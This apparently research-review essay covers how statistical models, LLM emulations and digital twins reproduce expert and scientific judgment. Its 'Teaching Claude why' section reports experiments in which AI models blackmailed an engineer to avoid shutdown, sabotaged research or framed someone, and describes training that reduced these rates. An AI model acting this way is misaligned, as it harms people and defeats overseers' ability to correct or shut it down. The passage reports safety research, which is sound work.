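Random weights did about as well as the judges' own weights, and equal weights did better in every study. A model's accuracy is therefore poor evidence that it has captured what the judge cares about. Sums with quite different weights often give similar results. For example, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 even when X and Y are unrelated, and more strongly if X and Y tend to rise together.

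The experimenters in the ellipse study calculated each ellipse's value by multiplying its size, shape and grayness in pairs and adding the products, so the importance of size, for instance, depended on the other two. A model that simply added the three quantities left out this dependence, but its predictions still correlated 0.97 with the true values.

Dawes explains that sums work well when a higher score on any cue points toward a higher outcome, whatever the other scores are. He thinks people are expert at making this possible, by choosing the cues and coding them in the right direction, but much worse at combining the results. In Hillel Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients and then rated the overall severity of the disease. Their ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a statistical model based on the features they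 had coded did.

Small choices in how inputs are coded can determine whether a model predicts better than the judge it copies. Dawes describes a study by Robert Libby in which 43 bank loan officers predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt. The officers were right 74% of the time and the models of them were right 72% of the time, which seemed to be an exception to the usual finding that models outperform the judges they copy. But the models used financial ratios, some of which had very uneven distributions. After Goldberg rescaled the ratios, 72% of the models beat the officers they copied.

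An emulation that reads research proposals has a harder job than these sums, because it has to work out from the text whether an experiment could fail instead of being given a score for it. A psychologist who supplies 11 test scores has already excluded distractions like the metal token that identified a hospital on an X-ray. The sums succeeded after people had chosen the inputs, and an emulation that has to do this itself is likely to pick up a shortcut.

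Researchers still build models of individual judges and draw conclusions from the models' weights. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that court judges generally consider similar kinds of information but weigh it differently. Age was important in every judge's model, while homelessness appeared to matter much more to one judge than to another. The paper presents this as a way to see what different judges value. To reduce the effect of chance on the feature rankings, it averages several measures of importance over 100 resamplings of the data. But a feature may still seem important only because it correlates with something nobody recorded, as with Hoffman's weights.

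### What the sums missed

Psychologists had found little evidence for experts' claim that their ratings depended on patterns among the cues. In *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment* (1995), Yoav Ganzach reexamined the question with Meehl's data. He attributed the earlier failures to a lack of good nonlinear models (models that are not simple weighted sums) and reported that models fit better when they included scatter, a measure of how widely a patient's scores are spread. Suppose two patients have the same average on two equally weighted scales, but one has two moderate scores and the other has a high score and a low one. A weighted sum rates them alike, but a clinician who gives extra weight to the high score will consider the second patient more disturbed.

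Ganzach (1997), in *Theory and Configurality in Clinical Judgments of Expert and Novice Psychologists*, found that scatter reliably affected the ratings of 25 of the 29 clinicians. The models explained 58% of the variation in the average clinician's ratings, and scatter contributed only about one percentage point of this. Ganzach could detect such a small effect because every clinician had rated 861 patients. With 200 patients, a standard test would detect an effect of this size only a little more than half the time. A developer with 200 of a researcher's reviews could easily miss a rule that the researcher uses all the time.

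The effect was stronger in the 13 staff psychologists than in the 16 trainees, but the two groups gave the individual scales nearly the same weights and were almost equally accurate (0.285 and 0.281). A model that copied only a clinician's weighted sum would have missed the main difference Ganzach found between experts and beginners, and checking the model's accuracy would not have revealed this.

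The sums missed some information that helped predict the diagnosis. Ganzach (1998), in *Nonlinear Models in Decision Making*, measured scatter separately for the scales associated with psychosis and those associated with neurosis, and added both measures to Goldberg's best formula for predicting the diagnosis. The correlation rose from 0.44 to 0.46 in one set of patients and from 0.41 to 0.45 in another. Ganzach suggests this was because one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis, so a single very high score could mean more than several moderate ones.

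These gains are small, and Dawes could fairly reply that a weighted sum captured most of what was predictable. The gains might be larger at a clinic where uneven scores are more common.

Ganzach's models are still paramorphic. He acknowledges that clinicians might simply add up the scores but treat the difference between high and very high as larger than it is numerically, which would also explain his results. The ratings alone cannot show which explanation is right, and he prefers his own because it is simpler and fits better with other findings.

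### Copies and second opinions

A funder might consult an emulation to check the researcher's verdict. For that purpose, it should not be too much like her. Suppose that half of all proposals are good, and that the researcher judges 80% of good proposals and 80% of bad ones correctly. If she approves a proposal, the chance that it is good is 80%. If another judge is just as accurate but makes unrelated mistakes, and also approves it, the chance rises to

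0.8 × 0.8 / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 94%

A perfect copy of the researcher would approve everything she approves, so its agreement would leave the chance at 80%. Many judges are only partly independent of her. If the other judge repeats her verdict half the time and decides independently the other half, its agreement raises the chance only to about 86%.

The same principle helps explain why averaging worked for Goldberg. The averaged ratings of his 29 clinicians were more accurate than those of the typical clinician or the typical model of a clinician. A model can remove one person's inconsistency, but averaging over many people can also cancel mistakes that come from individual habits, provided they don't all have the same habits.

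An emulation that learned from the researcher's verdicts can share her mistakes even if it reasons differently, so it may not provide this kind of independent check. If she has wrongly approved a certain kind of proposal for years, the emulation has probably learned to approve it too, though for different reasons. The funder would then overestimate how much their agreement shows, because they reached it by different reasoning.

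Goldberg quotes a similar warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser that a model will repeat any misconception its judges share. Meehl's clinicians seem to have shared one. *The weighing of pathological and non-pathological information in clinical judgment* (Ganzach, 2000) compared linear models of their ratings with a linear model of the actual diagnoses and found that the clinicians gave too much weight to signs of illness relative to signs of health. A model of such a clinician may be more consistent than the clinician, but it will keep this bias.

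Separately trained systems are not necessarily independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that language models grading other models' answers favored models similar to themselves, even after controlling for those models' accuracy. The graders included versions of Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1, which newer models have replaced, but the finding is a reason to measure independence instead of assuming it. A developer could compare two judges' mistakes on cases with known answers, though there may be few such cases in research, where answers may take years to arrive.

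### When people want a system to reason as they do

Accuracy may not be enough to persuade people to use a model. Dawes recalls that a veterans' hospital in Ann Arbor stopped using Goldberg's formula because it made obvious errors, although no clinician was known to have outperformed it. People may be reluctant to rely on a system whose mistakes they can't anticipate.

*Position* (Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that developers should learn to build "cognitively aligned" systems, which reason much as their users do and describe that reasoning truthfully, because some people and institutions may refuse to let any other kind of system act for them when the stakes are high. The paper doesn't claim that cognitively aligned systems are always best.

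An online survey of 150 Americans described three kinds of AI. "Human-Reasoning AI" accurately explains its reasoning, which mirrors that of a thoughtful, informed person. "Machine-Reasoning AI" also explains itself accurately, but its reasoning can feel foreign. "Process-Hidden AI" can't accurately explain how it reached its answer. When all three were equally accurate, 86.6% of participants could imagine a situation in which they would prefer Human-Reasoning AI.

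Participants could answer yes to that question by imagining a single situation. Across 16 specific uses, a statistically clear majority chose Human-Reasoning AI for only five, including advice on moral dilemmas, medical allocation, bail decisions and the choice of military targets. Participants tended to prefer Machine-Reasoning AI for troubleshooting software and flagging credit card fraud.

The survey also asked about self-driving cars that must choose whom to protect in an accident, and about systems that allocate kidneys. More than a quarter of participants considered it essential that the AI decide "similarly to how you would with sufficient time and information," and another quarter considered it very desirable. This wording could mean similar verdicts or similar reasons. A separate ranking question is clearer, because participants assumed that every system matched their own decisions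 equally well. They usually preferred a system with human-like reasoning over one with foreign reasoning, even when they could understand both but change only the second.

Participants also rated, from 0 to 5, how much various qualities would increase their trust. The rating for deciding as they would was 0.37 points higher in high-stakes situations than in low-stakes ones, the smallest increase of any quality. The increase was 0.80 for a clear explanation and 0.76 for correcting errors or biases that participants were themselves prone to. A faithful copy would not correct those biases. People seem to want a system that reasons as they would at their best, which is closer to Goldberg's models than to an exact copy.

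The survey is preliminary, and Keswani and colleagues call for more research with other populations and kinds of expertise. It shows what people prefer, not which systems are more reliable. Its questions stipulate equal accuracy, so they leave out the choice that Goldberg's results present, between a familiar way of reasoning and a slightly more accurate one. Preferring familiar reasoning also wouldn't protect participants from a system that describes its reasoning in familiar terms but actually reasons differently. Keswani and colleagues recognize this risk, so they also ask for explanations that someone can verify.

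They also object that a weighted sum cannot represent rules with thresholds, like that of the judge who rejects a proposal if either score is below 6. In their earlier interviews about kidney allocation, many people described such rules. Nobody knows whether the people interviewed followed the rules they described, but if they did, a weighted sum could have predicted most of their choices and still missed a limit they cared about.

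Keswani and colleagues also suggest that reasoning has to match more closely in some respects than in others. They cite research on military medics, who must decide which patients to treat first. Medics said they would delegate these decisions to colleagues who accepted more or less personal risk than they did, within a professionally acceptable range. But medics who ignored patients' group membership were often unwilling to delegate to colleagues who favored their own group. A single agreement score would not distinguish between these two kinds of difference, and the kind that medics were often unwilling to accept might change fewer decisions.

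## What emulations of real people get right and wrong

Goldberg's formulas could predict a clinician's judgments only after each patient had been reduced to 11 test scores. A language model can read ordinary text, so a developer can give it a researcher's papers and ask it to approach a problem as she would. Several groups have compared these emulations with the people they copy, and others have trained models to predict the judgments of a whole field.

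### Following a researcher to a new topic

Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, tested whether a model can follow a researcher's thinking from one topic to another. They collected 3,422 first-author papers by 217 prominent AI researchers, sorted each researcher's papers by topic, and set aside the most recent topic for testing. The test papers were most often about two years newer than the rest.

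The main experiments cover 100 of these researchers. Ten doctoral students annotated the researchers' papers by hand, marking the passages in each introduction that gave the background, motivation, general approach and detailed solution. A model then received the problem from one of the test papers and had to write an approach and a solution. If it had learned how the researcher thinks, and not only which methods she uses, its answer should resemble hers on the new topic too.

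Gu and colleagues varied what else the model received. In the condition that matters most for emulation, it received two of the researcher's papers on earlier topics. In the others, it received nothing extra, two papers by someone else, two of the researcher's other papers on the test topic, or the test paper's real motivation and core idea. A smaller model, GPT-5-nano, scored each answer from 1 to 5 on five aspects of the researcher's thinking. The table gives the scores for GPT-5.1.

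| What GPT-5.1 received | Premises | Strategy | Logic | Wording | Avoiding methods the author rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the author | 4.16 | 4.39 | 4.12 | 3.81 | 4.40 |
| Another author's papers | 4.08 | 4.33 | 4.00 | 3.77 | 4.32 |
| The author's earlier papers | 4.26 | 4.45 | 4.14 | 3.84 | 4.42 |
| The author's papers on the test topic | 4.51 | 4.63 | 4.34 | 3.99 | 4.52 |
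| The test paper's real motivation | 4.64 | 4.69 | 4.48 | 4.08 | 4.61 |

The researcher's earlier papers made very little difference. They raised GPT-5.1's average over the five scores from 4.18 to 4.22. Gemini 2.5 averaged 3.81 with or without them.

Every model did better with the right author's papers than with someone else's, which Gu and colleagues take as evidence that models respond to individual habits. But GPT-5.1 scored lower with someone else's papers than with none. Of the 0.12-point gap between its scores with the right and wrong author's papers, about 0.08 came from the harm done by the wrong papers and less than 0.05 from any help given by the right ones.

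Papers on the test topic helped more. Gu and colleagues conclude that models rely on similar content because they can't extract a way of thinking that carries over between topics. That may be right, but two papers on a topic, by any author, would help almost anyone write about it. None of the five conditions supplied another author's papers on the test topic, so the scores can't be used to tell whether the models had learned about the author or just the subject.

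### What human raters saw

Three senior doctoral students also read 100 answers per condition, one for each researcher. When GPT-5.1 had the researcher's earlier papers, they judged that 9% of its answers had no relation to her thinking, 51% only imitated her earlier work, 38% tried to follow her thinking but failed, and 2% transferred it successfully. They found no successful transfers for Qwen-3-235B, a large open model. Even with papers on the test topic, the success rates were only 4% for GPT-5.1 and 1% for Qwen. Success was clearly rare, though differences this small could be due to chance in samples of 100.

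These ratings are hard to reconcile with GPT-5-nano's. Under its scoring guide, an answer that any researcher in the field could have written gets a 3, yet GPT-5.1 averaged 4.18 for answers written without any information about the author. The problem description may have included some of the author's perspective, or GPT-5-nano may have scored competent writing as individual thinking. Either way, a developer who saw only the automatic scores would have thought the emulations much better than the human raters did.

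The human ratings have weaknesses too. The raters' agreement was 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they often disagreed about which category an answer belonged in. They also rated only models' answers, so nobody knows how often a close colleague of each researcher would have failed at the same task. The colleagues might also have failed most of the time.

The material limits what the study can establish. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that discussion with peers, revision and the conventions of the field all shape an introduction. An author who found a method by accident may still present it as the answer to a carefully framed problem. A model that fails to reproduce the reasons stated in an introduction may therefore still have matched the researcher's actual thinking. Two earlier papers are also a small sample of a researcher's work, and a model given all of it might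 do better.

### Training one model on everyone

Gu and colleagues then tried training instead of prompting, using two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B. Training a separate copy for each researcher hardly changed the scores for reasoning. Training a single model on all the researchers, with a written profile specifying which one to imitate, lowered most of those scores.

Word overlap between Qwen-3-8B's answers and the researcher's real text rose from 23.1 to 27.2, but the model's logic score fell from 3.44 to 2.59, and its other four scores fell too. Llama-3.1-8B scored lower on four of the same five measures and improved only at avoiding methods the researcher rejects. A developer who tracked only word overlap would have counted both models as successes.

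Gu and colleagues suggest that training on many people averages away what is distinctive about each. Their results fit that explanation but don't rule out others. The trained Qwen-3-8B also wrote solutions less similar in substance to the real ones, so it may instead have become worse at planning research.

The largest gain came from prompting the model to write a draft, look up the author's past work and rewrite the draft to fit a profile of the author. This raised Qwen-3-8B's score for logic to 3.97. But the profile described the author's premises, strategy, logic, keywords and dislikes, the same five aspects that GPT-5-nano scored, so the model had information about what the scorer would look for. The human raters did not assess these answers.

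### Accuracy that demographics can match

Survey answers avoid one difficulty with papers, because researchers can ask a person and that person's emulation the same new question and compare the replies directly. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) did this on a large scale. They built each digital twin, a language model that answers as a particular person, by giving GPT-4.1 that person's answers to 500 questions about personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background.

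They ran 19 studies, whose plans they registered in advance, with 164 outcomes such as how willing someone was to share an article or apply for a job. Some of the studies were new or unpublished, which limited the scope for repeating known results. For each outcome they calculated

accuracy = 1 − (average gap between person and twin) / (range of the scale)

The twins' accuracy averaged 0.748, compared with 0.629 for random answers. When people from the same panel repeated an earlier set of questions, they matched their own previous answers with an accuracy of 0.817. Dividing 0.748 by 0.817 suggests that the twins were 92% as accurate as the people themselves, but they covered only about 63% of the distance from the random baseline to 0.817. Both figures are rough because the repeated questions were not the ones in the 19 studies.

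The formula rewards cautious guesses. If people's answers were spread evenly over a scale, someone who always chose the midpoint would be off by a quarter of the range on average and score 0.75. The twins tended toward caution, since their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes.

Peng and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1 only 14 demographic facts about each person, such as age, education and political party. Its accuracy was not significantly lower than with the full set of answers. Most of the twins' accuracy therefore came from patterns in how demographically similar people, or people in general, tend to answer.

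The extra detail did help the twins capture differences between individuals. For each outcome, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which is high if people who give high answers have twins that do too. It averaged only 0.197, but it was positive for 157 outcomes and higher with full information than with demographics alone. Accuracy hardly reflected this improvement. On a question about lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy rose only from 0.892 to 0.907. A conventional statistical model would have needed data from about 180 people in the same study to match the twins' correlations.

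### Agreeing with her or with everyone

A high correlation with a person's scores can also be misleading, because an emulation can achieve it without learning anything specific to that person. Suppose a researcher scores four proposals 9, 7, 4 and 2, while reviewers in her field give them 8, 6, 5 and 3 on average. An emulation that returned the field's averages would correlate 0.98 with her scores, though it would have learned only how reviewers in general rate the proposals. To find out whether it had learned anything about her in particular, a developer would have to check whether it tracked how her scores differ from those of other reviewers.

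*Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) reports both kinds of correlation for twins built from the same panel. Across 17 tasks, the models' accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations across questions for a single person were medium to large, but correlations across people for a single question were mostly below 0.30. In about half the tasks, the correlations across people were no higher than random answers could produce. Peng and colleagues use the same difference to explain why an earlier study of twins, which compared answers across questions, reported higher correlations than theirs.

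Zhang and Ma asked digital twins to predict people's personality scores. Twins given only the parts of a person's record most relevant to personality did nearly as well as twins given the whole record, and much better than twins given only demographics. A developer might therefore emulate a researcher better with a few dozen of her reviews than with everything she has published.

People's answers to personality questionnaires normally fall into five groups, one for each major trait. One model's twins reproduced these groups whatever information they received, but no model's twins reproduced how strongly each question was tied to its group. More than half of the questions differed significantly from the human pattern in this respect. These differences did not show up in the twins' overall accuracy.

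### What moves people but not their twins

Many psychology experiments change one feature of a question and measure how much people's answers shift. These experiments can show whether a twin depends on the same considerations as the person, including ones the person would not defend. Zhang and Ma tested twins on 16 such effects that had appeared in the human sample. Depending on the model, the twins reproduced between 5 and 11 of them, with DeepSeek V4-Flash's twins reproducing the most.

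One experiment tests anchoring, the tendency of an arbitrary number to pull people's estimates toward it. People tend to give a higher estimate of how many countries Africa has if they first see a high number. The twins hardly responded to the number, because the models knew the answer. Twins built on Qwen 2.5 Max replied "54" in 99.95% of cases. Another experiment uses a scenario about a vaccine, which around 45% of people typically refuse. In the five models for which Zhang and Ma give a rate, between 0.2% and 9.4% of the twins refused it.

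These twins were often more sensible than the people they emulated, and Goldberg's models were usually more accurate than the clinicians. But Goldberg's models gave the evidence the same weights each clinician usually gave it, while a twin that recalls a fact where the person guesses is not answering the way the person does.

Models can also respond too little to changes that ought to matter. Schröder and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, reworded moral scenarios and found that people's ratings shifted more than the models' did. A model can thus agree with people about the original scenarios but disagree with them when rewording changes what happened.

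### Learning taste from citations

The emulations above relied on one person's record, which is always short. Other researchers have trained models on the judgments of whole fields, which supply far more examples. Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, used citations as a measure of those judgments. They assembled 720,341 pairs of papers, matched by field and date, in which one paper had significantly more citations than the other. Their model reads the two titles and abstracts, writes out some reasoning and picks the paper it expects to have more citations.

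The best version chose correctly for 82.7% of held-out pairs, compared with 69.7% before training. An answer counted as correct only if the model picked the right paper in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 81.6% without this training, although it may have already known some of the papers' reputations.

Tong and colleagues tested how far the ability carried over. Accuracy was 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training period. When the target was reviewers' scores for submissions to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, training raised accuracy from 76.8% to 88.5%. They also compared papers linked to the same faculty member, so that an author's fame could not determine the answer, and papers on closely matched topics. Training still improved accuracy by 8.3 to 11.8 percentage points.

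This is stronger evidence than a single held-out test because it rules out several simple shortcuts, but it doesn't show what the model relies on instead. Training rewarded the model only for a correct choice, not for the reasoning it wrote beforehand. In an example that Tong and colleagues print, the model considers "citation momentum" and how lasting each topic is likely to be. Both are sensible to consider when predicting citations, but they would be poor reasons for a reviewer to approve a paper.

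A model trained only on computer science papers scored 70.9% on physics papers, up from 64.4% before training but well below the 81.2% it reached after training on physics as well. So only part of what it learned carried over to the new field. None of these tests would show whether the model's judgments depend on whether an experiment could fail. Tong and colleagues leave judging the feasibility of experimental designs to future work, and note that the model sees mainly titles and abstracts.

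### Learning taste from journals

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object that citations accumulate for years after publication and depend partly on a journal's prestige, so they trained models to predict the journal decision instead. From each published article they extracted a short pitch containing only the research question and its theoretical framing. The models had to predict which of four tiers the article's journal belonged to, based on the journal's standing.

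On new articles, the accuracy of the best model for each of eight fields ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology. Guessing would have been right 25% of the time. In management, Gong and colleagues also asked 48 journal editors and editorial board members to sort the pitches. The best trained model was right 59.2% of the time, while the experts averaged 36.2% individually. Their majority vote was right for 41.6% of the pitches on which it produced a winner.

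The comparison somewhat favors the model because it had trained on 4,479 pitches with their tiers, while the experts had to guess from a summary where a paper would end up. Journals had decided after seeing the methods and results, which the pitch left out. Still, the small model predicted the outcomes better than experts who had inside knowledge of these journals.

Predicting the field's verdicts is a different task from emulating one of its experts. Suppose the model is right 59.2% of the time and an expert 36.2%, and that their mistakes are unrelated and spread evenly over the wrong tiers. They would then agree on only

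0.592 × 0.362 + 0.408 × 0.638 / 3 = 30%

of pitches, barely more than chance. The experts themselves agreed on exact tiers at close to the chance rate, though they agreed better on which pitches were stronger. A funder who wanted this particular editor's opinion would not get it from a model trained on what journals published.

### What the journal model may be relying on

Gong and colleagues trained these models to return only a tier, so there are no stated reasons to examine. They argue that the models can't be using surface cues, because they scored near chance before training. But this shows only that the untrained models had not learned which cues to use. BERT, too, had to learn from its training data that overlapping words predict an answer. Some journals may favor certain topics or phrases, and a few thousand examples might be enough for a model to learn them.

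They also found that the models were more confident when they were right. In the most confident tenth of cases, accuracy averaged 94.6% across fields. This is useful for deciding which pitches a person should look at. Gong and colleagues also treat it as a sign of real judgment, but a shortcut can be well calibrated too. The emulation in the running example could be very confident and usually correct about familiar proposals full of interpretability evidence.

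The most informative result came from shortening the pitches to brief statements of the idea, which removed most of the theoretical framing and the language promoting the contribution. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 57.5% on the full pitches to 33.3% on the short ones, while GPT-4.1's fell only from 55.0% to 49.2%. The two models had trained on the same verdicts and matched them about equally well on the full pitches, yet they must have depended on the text in different ways. A developer going by ordinary test scores would have chosen GPT-4.1-nano, which was also cheaper.

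Standards also change. A model trained on articles from 2015 to 2020 scored 46.7% on the new articles, compared with 58.3% for the same kind of model trained on recent ones. The model trained on older articles placed about 50% too many pitches in the top tier, which Gong and colleagues attribute to journals becoming more selective. It was also trained on about a quarter fewer examples, which may explain some of the difference.

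Finally, Gong and colleagues rewarded a model for reaching the right tier after writing out its reasoning, as Tong and colleagues had done with citations. It scored 40.3%, lower than every model trained to give the tier directly. They take this to mean that judgments of quality are hard to put into words. That would matter to anyone trying to copy an expert's reasons, but the evidence comes from one training setup in one field, and Tong and colleagues succeeded with a similar method on a different target.

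### Asking the scientists themselves

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, collected individual scientists' opinions instead of using citations and journal tiers to stand in for the opinions of many people. They took the central puzzle from each of a large set of recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, had 26 language models propose hypotheses about it, and sent the hypotheses to the preprints' authors. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true, and willingness to adopt the idea.

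Bao and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research to rate the same hypotheses as scientists, with and without a persona based on each scientist's own ideas. No model's ratings correlated above 0.35 with the scientists' on any quality. The persona helped marginally in most settings. With a model that could also search the literature, it made no significant difference overall, and it made the novelty ratings worse when the search results and the persona conflicted about what was new. The models also scored nearly everything somewhat above the middle of the scale, so they had little chance of matching a scientist who thought one idea excellent and another worthless. More recent models may do better.

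Training a model on the ratings worked better than describing the rater to it. Bao and colleagues trained a model with 14 billion parameters to predict which of two hypotheses the same scientist had rated higher. In biology, the model was right 69% of the time for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability, where guessing would score 50%. They calculated that two reviewers comparing the same two conference papers agree on which is better 61% of the time. That is only a loose benchmark, since the reviewers judged complete submissions and the scientists judged ideas derived from their own work.

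The trained model scores an idea without information about who is rating it, so it can learn only what scientists have in common. In the survey, though, scientists were more willing to adopt ideas that resembled the hypotheses in their own papers. They rated such ideas as less novel but more feasible and more likely to be true. An emulation would need information about the scientist's own hypotheses to reproduce this preference, and a developer would have to decide whether the preference was worth reproducing.

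Senior scientists were also less willing to adopt the models' ideas, although they did not rate the ideas lower in quality. Two scientists could therefore agree about how novel, feasible and probable an idea is and still disagree about whether to pursue it. An emulation that matched all of a senior scientist's quality ratings could still recommend work she would decline to do.

### Ideas the models seldom propose

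People might ask an emulated researcher for ideas as well as judgments. Tong and colleagues trained a second model to propose follow-up studies, rewarding it when their citation predictor ranked its proposal above others. Three language models acting as judges chose its ideas over those of the untrained version 81.5% of the time. The figure was 73.0% when the reward came from a model that had never trained on citations, so much of the improvement did not depend on learning which papers get cited. Nobody carried out the proposed studies. In the survey by Bao and colleagues, model judges agreed only weakly with scientists, which is a reason to doubt that researchers would make the same choices.

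Bao and colleagues compared the models' hypotheses with those in the scientists' own papers. Models that answer without extended reasoning tended to propose similar ideas to one another, while reasoning models' ideas varied more. Every model proposed fewer null hypotheses (claims that two things are unrelated or that a treatment has no effect) than the scientists did, and even the systems that could search the web rarely suggested one. Bao and colleagues think this is because scientists seldom publish null results, so models are exposed to little writing about ideas that turned out to be wrong. The comparison is not quite even, because the scientists' hypotheses come from finished papers and some scientists may have settled on a null hypothesis only after seeing their data.

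The reviewer in the running example often looks for null results. An emulation that seldom thinks of null results could still recognize one described in the proposal. It would be more likely to go wrong when the proposal doesn't mention a possible null result that the reviewer would have thought of herself.

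## Whether training on reasons carries over better

The emulation in the running example learned from verdicts alone. Its developer could also train it on the reviews in which the researcher explained her verdicts, hoping it would then apply her reasons to unfamiliar proposals. Whether this works depends partly on what the reviews contain.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. If the emulation writes its review before its verdict, the verdict can depend on the review. Instead of minimizing only −log p(verdict | proposal), training then minimizes

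−log p(review | proposal) − log p(verdict | proposal, review)

where the bar means "given." Suppose every approval in the record includes the sentence "This experiment could fail." A system that relies on interpretability evidence can predict that sentence as easily as it predicts the approval, because the evidence accompanies both. But suppose a review says that the method will have failed if a particular internal signal is still there after training. To predict that, the system has to find the result in the proposal that would count against the method. Specific reasons therefore rule out more shortcuts than general ones.

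Reviews also contain much besides reasons. If a review has 300 tokens and the verdict has one, the verdict is one of 301 terms in the loss, and the model can lower many of the others by copying the researcher's style. This may partly explain why Qwen3-8B came closer to researchers' wording but did worse on their logic after Gu and colleagues trained it on the researchers' papers.

### Rewards for steps

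Developers first rewarded systems for their steps in mathematics, where each step can be right or wrong on its own. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2022 method called STaR, in which a model writes out its steps and then trains on the solutions that reached the right answer. This rewards a faulty step if the answer is right. Process supervision avoids that by giving feedback on each step. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Hunter Lightman and colleagues showed it worked better for mathematics than feedback on answers alone. Even so, the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a prominent reasoning model, rewarded only the answer and its format.

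The steps in a researcher's review have no answer key. A developer can check whether an emulation's stated reasons match the researcher's, or train the emulation on explanations and see whether its verdicts on new questions improve.

### Teaching Claude why

The best-known evidence that explanations help comes from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In 2025 it reported that models from several companies sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) blame Claude 4's failures largely on its safety training, which consisted mostly of ordinary chats. The dilemmas were new to the model because they had it act on its own with software tools.

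Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several kinds of text and averaged its misbehavior over three tests, which tempted it to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Good conduct in scenarios like the tests, 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Good conduct with ethical reasoning, about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
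| Good conduct with ethical reasoning, about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas, 3 million tokens | about 1% |
| The same kind of advice without the final rewriting | 19% |

For the first dataset, Claude generated scenarios in which an assistant could reach its goal by doing something unethical, and the researchers kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant declined. Although these scenarios were very similar to the tests, training on them reduced the model's misbehavior only from 22% to 15%.

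The researchers then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as telling the assistant to admit uncertainty and oppose deception, and deleted the instructions before training. They again kept only transcripts of good conduct. The assistant was now more likely to discuss its values and obligations instead of ignoring the temptation. With the best set of instructions, misbehavior fell to about 3%. The researchers got similar results when they repeated some comparisons with exactly 8,000 transcripts in each dataset, so the amount of data does not explain the difference.

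In the advice dataset, a user faces the dilemma and the assistant only discusses it. One prompt concerns a copyright dispute over AI-generated content. These conversations were much less like the tests, but 3 million tokens of them worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The model trained on them also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehavior.

To write the advice, Claude drafted and revised the user's question, answered it, and then rewrote the answer to follow the relevant part of its constitution, a document that describes the values and character Anthropic wants it to have. When Claude didn't revise the questions, the misbehavior rate was 2%, which is within the margin of error. When it didn't rewrite the answers, the rate was 19%, almost as high as with no additional training. So nearly all the benefit of training on these conversations about ethical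 dilemmas depended on the quality of the answers.

The rewriting could have improved the recommended action, the reasons for it and the prose all at once, so it is hard to tell which mattered. The comparison between 15% and 3% is cleaner because both datasets contained only good conduct in similar scenarios, but the extra instructions may have changed the tone of the responses. A stricter experiment would attach equally polished but irrelevant reasons to the same actions.

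Kutasov and colleagues also use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the assistant gives the user. They switched off the separate thinking text that Claude can produce before answering. Their results are good evidence that training on explanations changes what a model does, but weaker evidence that the model acts for the reasons it gives.

Anthropic designed both the training and the tests. Kutasov and colleagues warn that the tests cover a limited set of situations and that other developers might get different results. The tests also measure whether a model avoids conduct that almost everyone condemns. But an emulation of a researcher has to match her verdicts on questions on which good reviewers disagree, and she has probably never written a constitution for it to follow.

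### When the examples leave the value open

An experiment on a related method is closer to the emulation's problem. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) first trained models on documents discussing the values the models were supposed to have, and then on examples of the desired behavior. In a toy case, two models learned from identical examples of preferences about cheese, but one model's documents explained the preferences by a concern for affordability and the other's by a pro-American outlook. In wider tests, each model followed the value in its own documents.

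The examples fit both values, so the explanations determined how the models treated new questions. A developer might use the same method to steer an emulation away from the interpretability shortcut, training it on documents that say the researcher approves of experiments that could fail, without finding new proposals. But Li and colleagues knew which value they wanted. If the researcher misdescribes her own reasons, the documents will steer the emulation toward her description.

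Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution and on stories in which fictional AIs behave well and the narration explains their decisions. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although few if any of the stories resembled the test. In another experiment, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

The models still gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think." They had apparently learned about Claude's principles without fully adopting them. An emulation could likewise learn the researcher's standards but not use them in its own judgments.

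OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging early results. OpenAI trained a model on documents that Tice and colleagues had used to make models more or less aligned. The misaligned documents made the model behave worse in situations close to the ones they described, but this effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason at length. On more realistic chat and agent tests, the choice between aligned and misaligned documents made little difference. OpenAI used different documents from Anthropic and did not compare texts with and without reasons. Still, the results suggest that what a model learns from documents may not survive later training, although it did in Anthropic's work.

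### Rewarding a judge for its reasons

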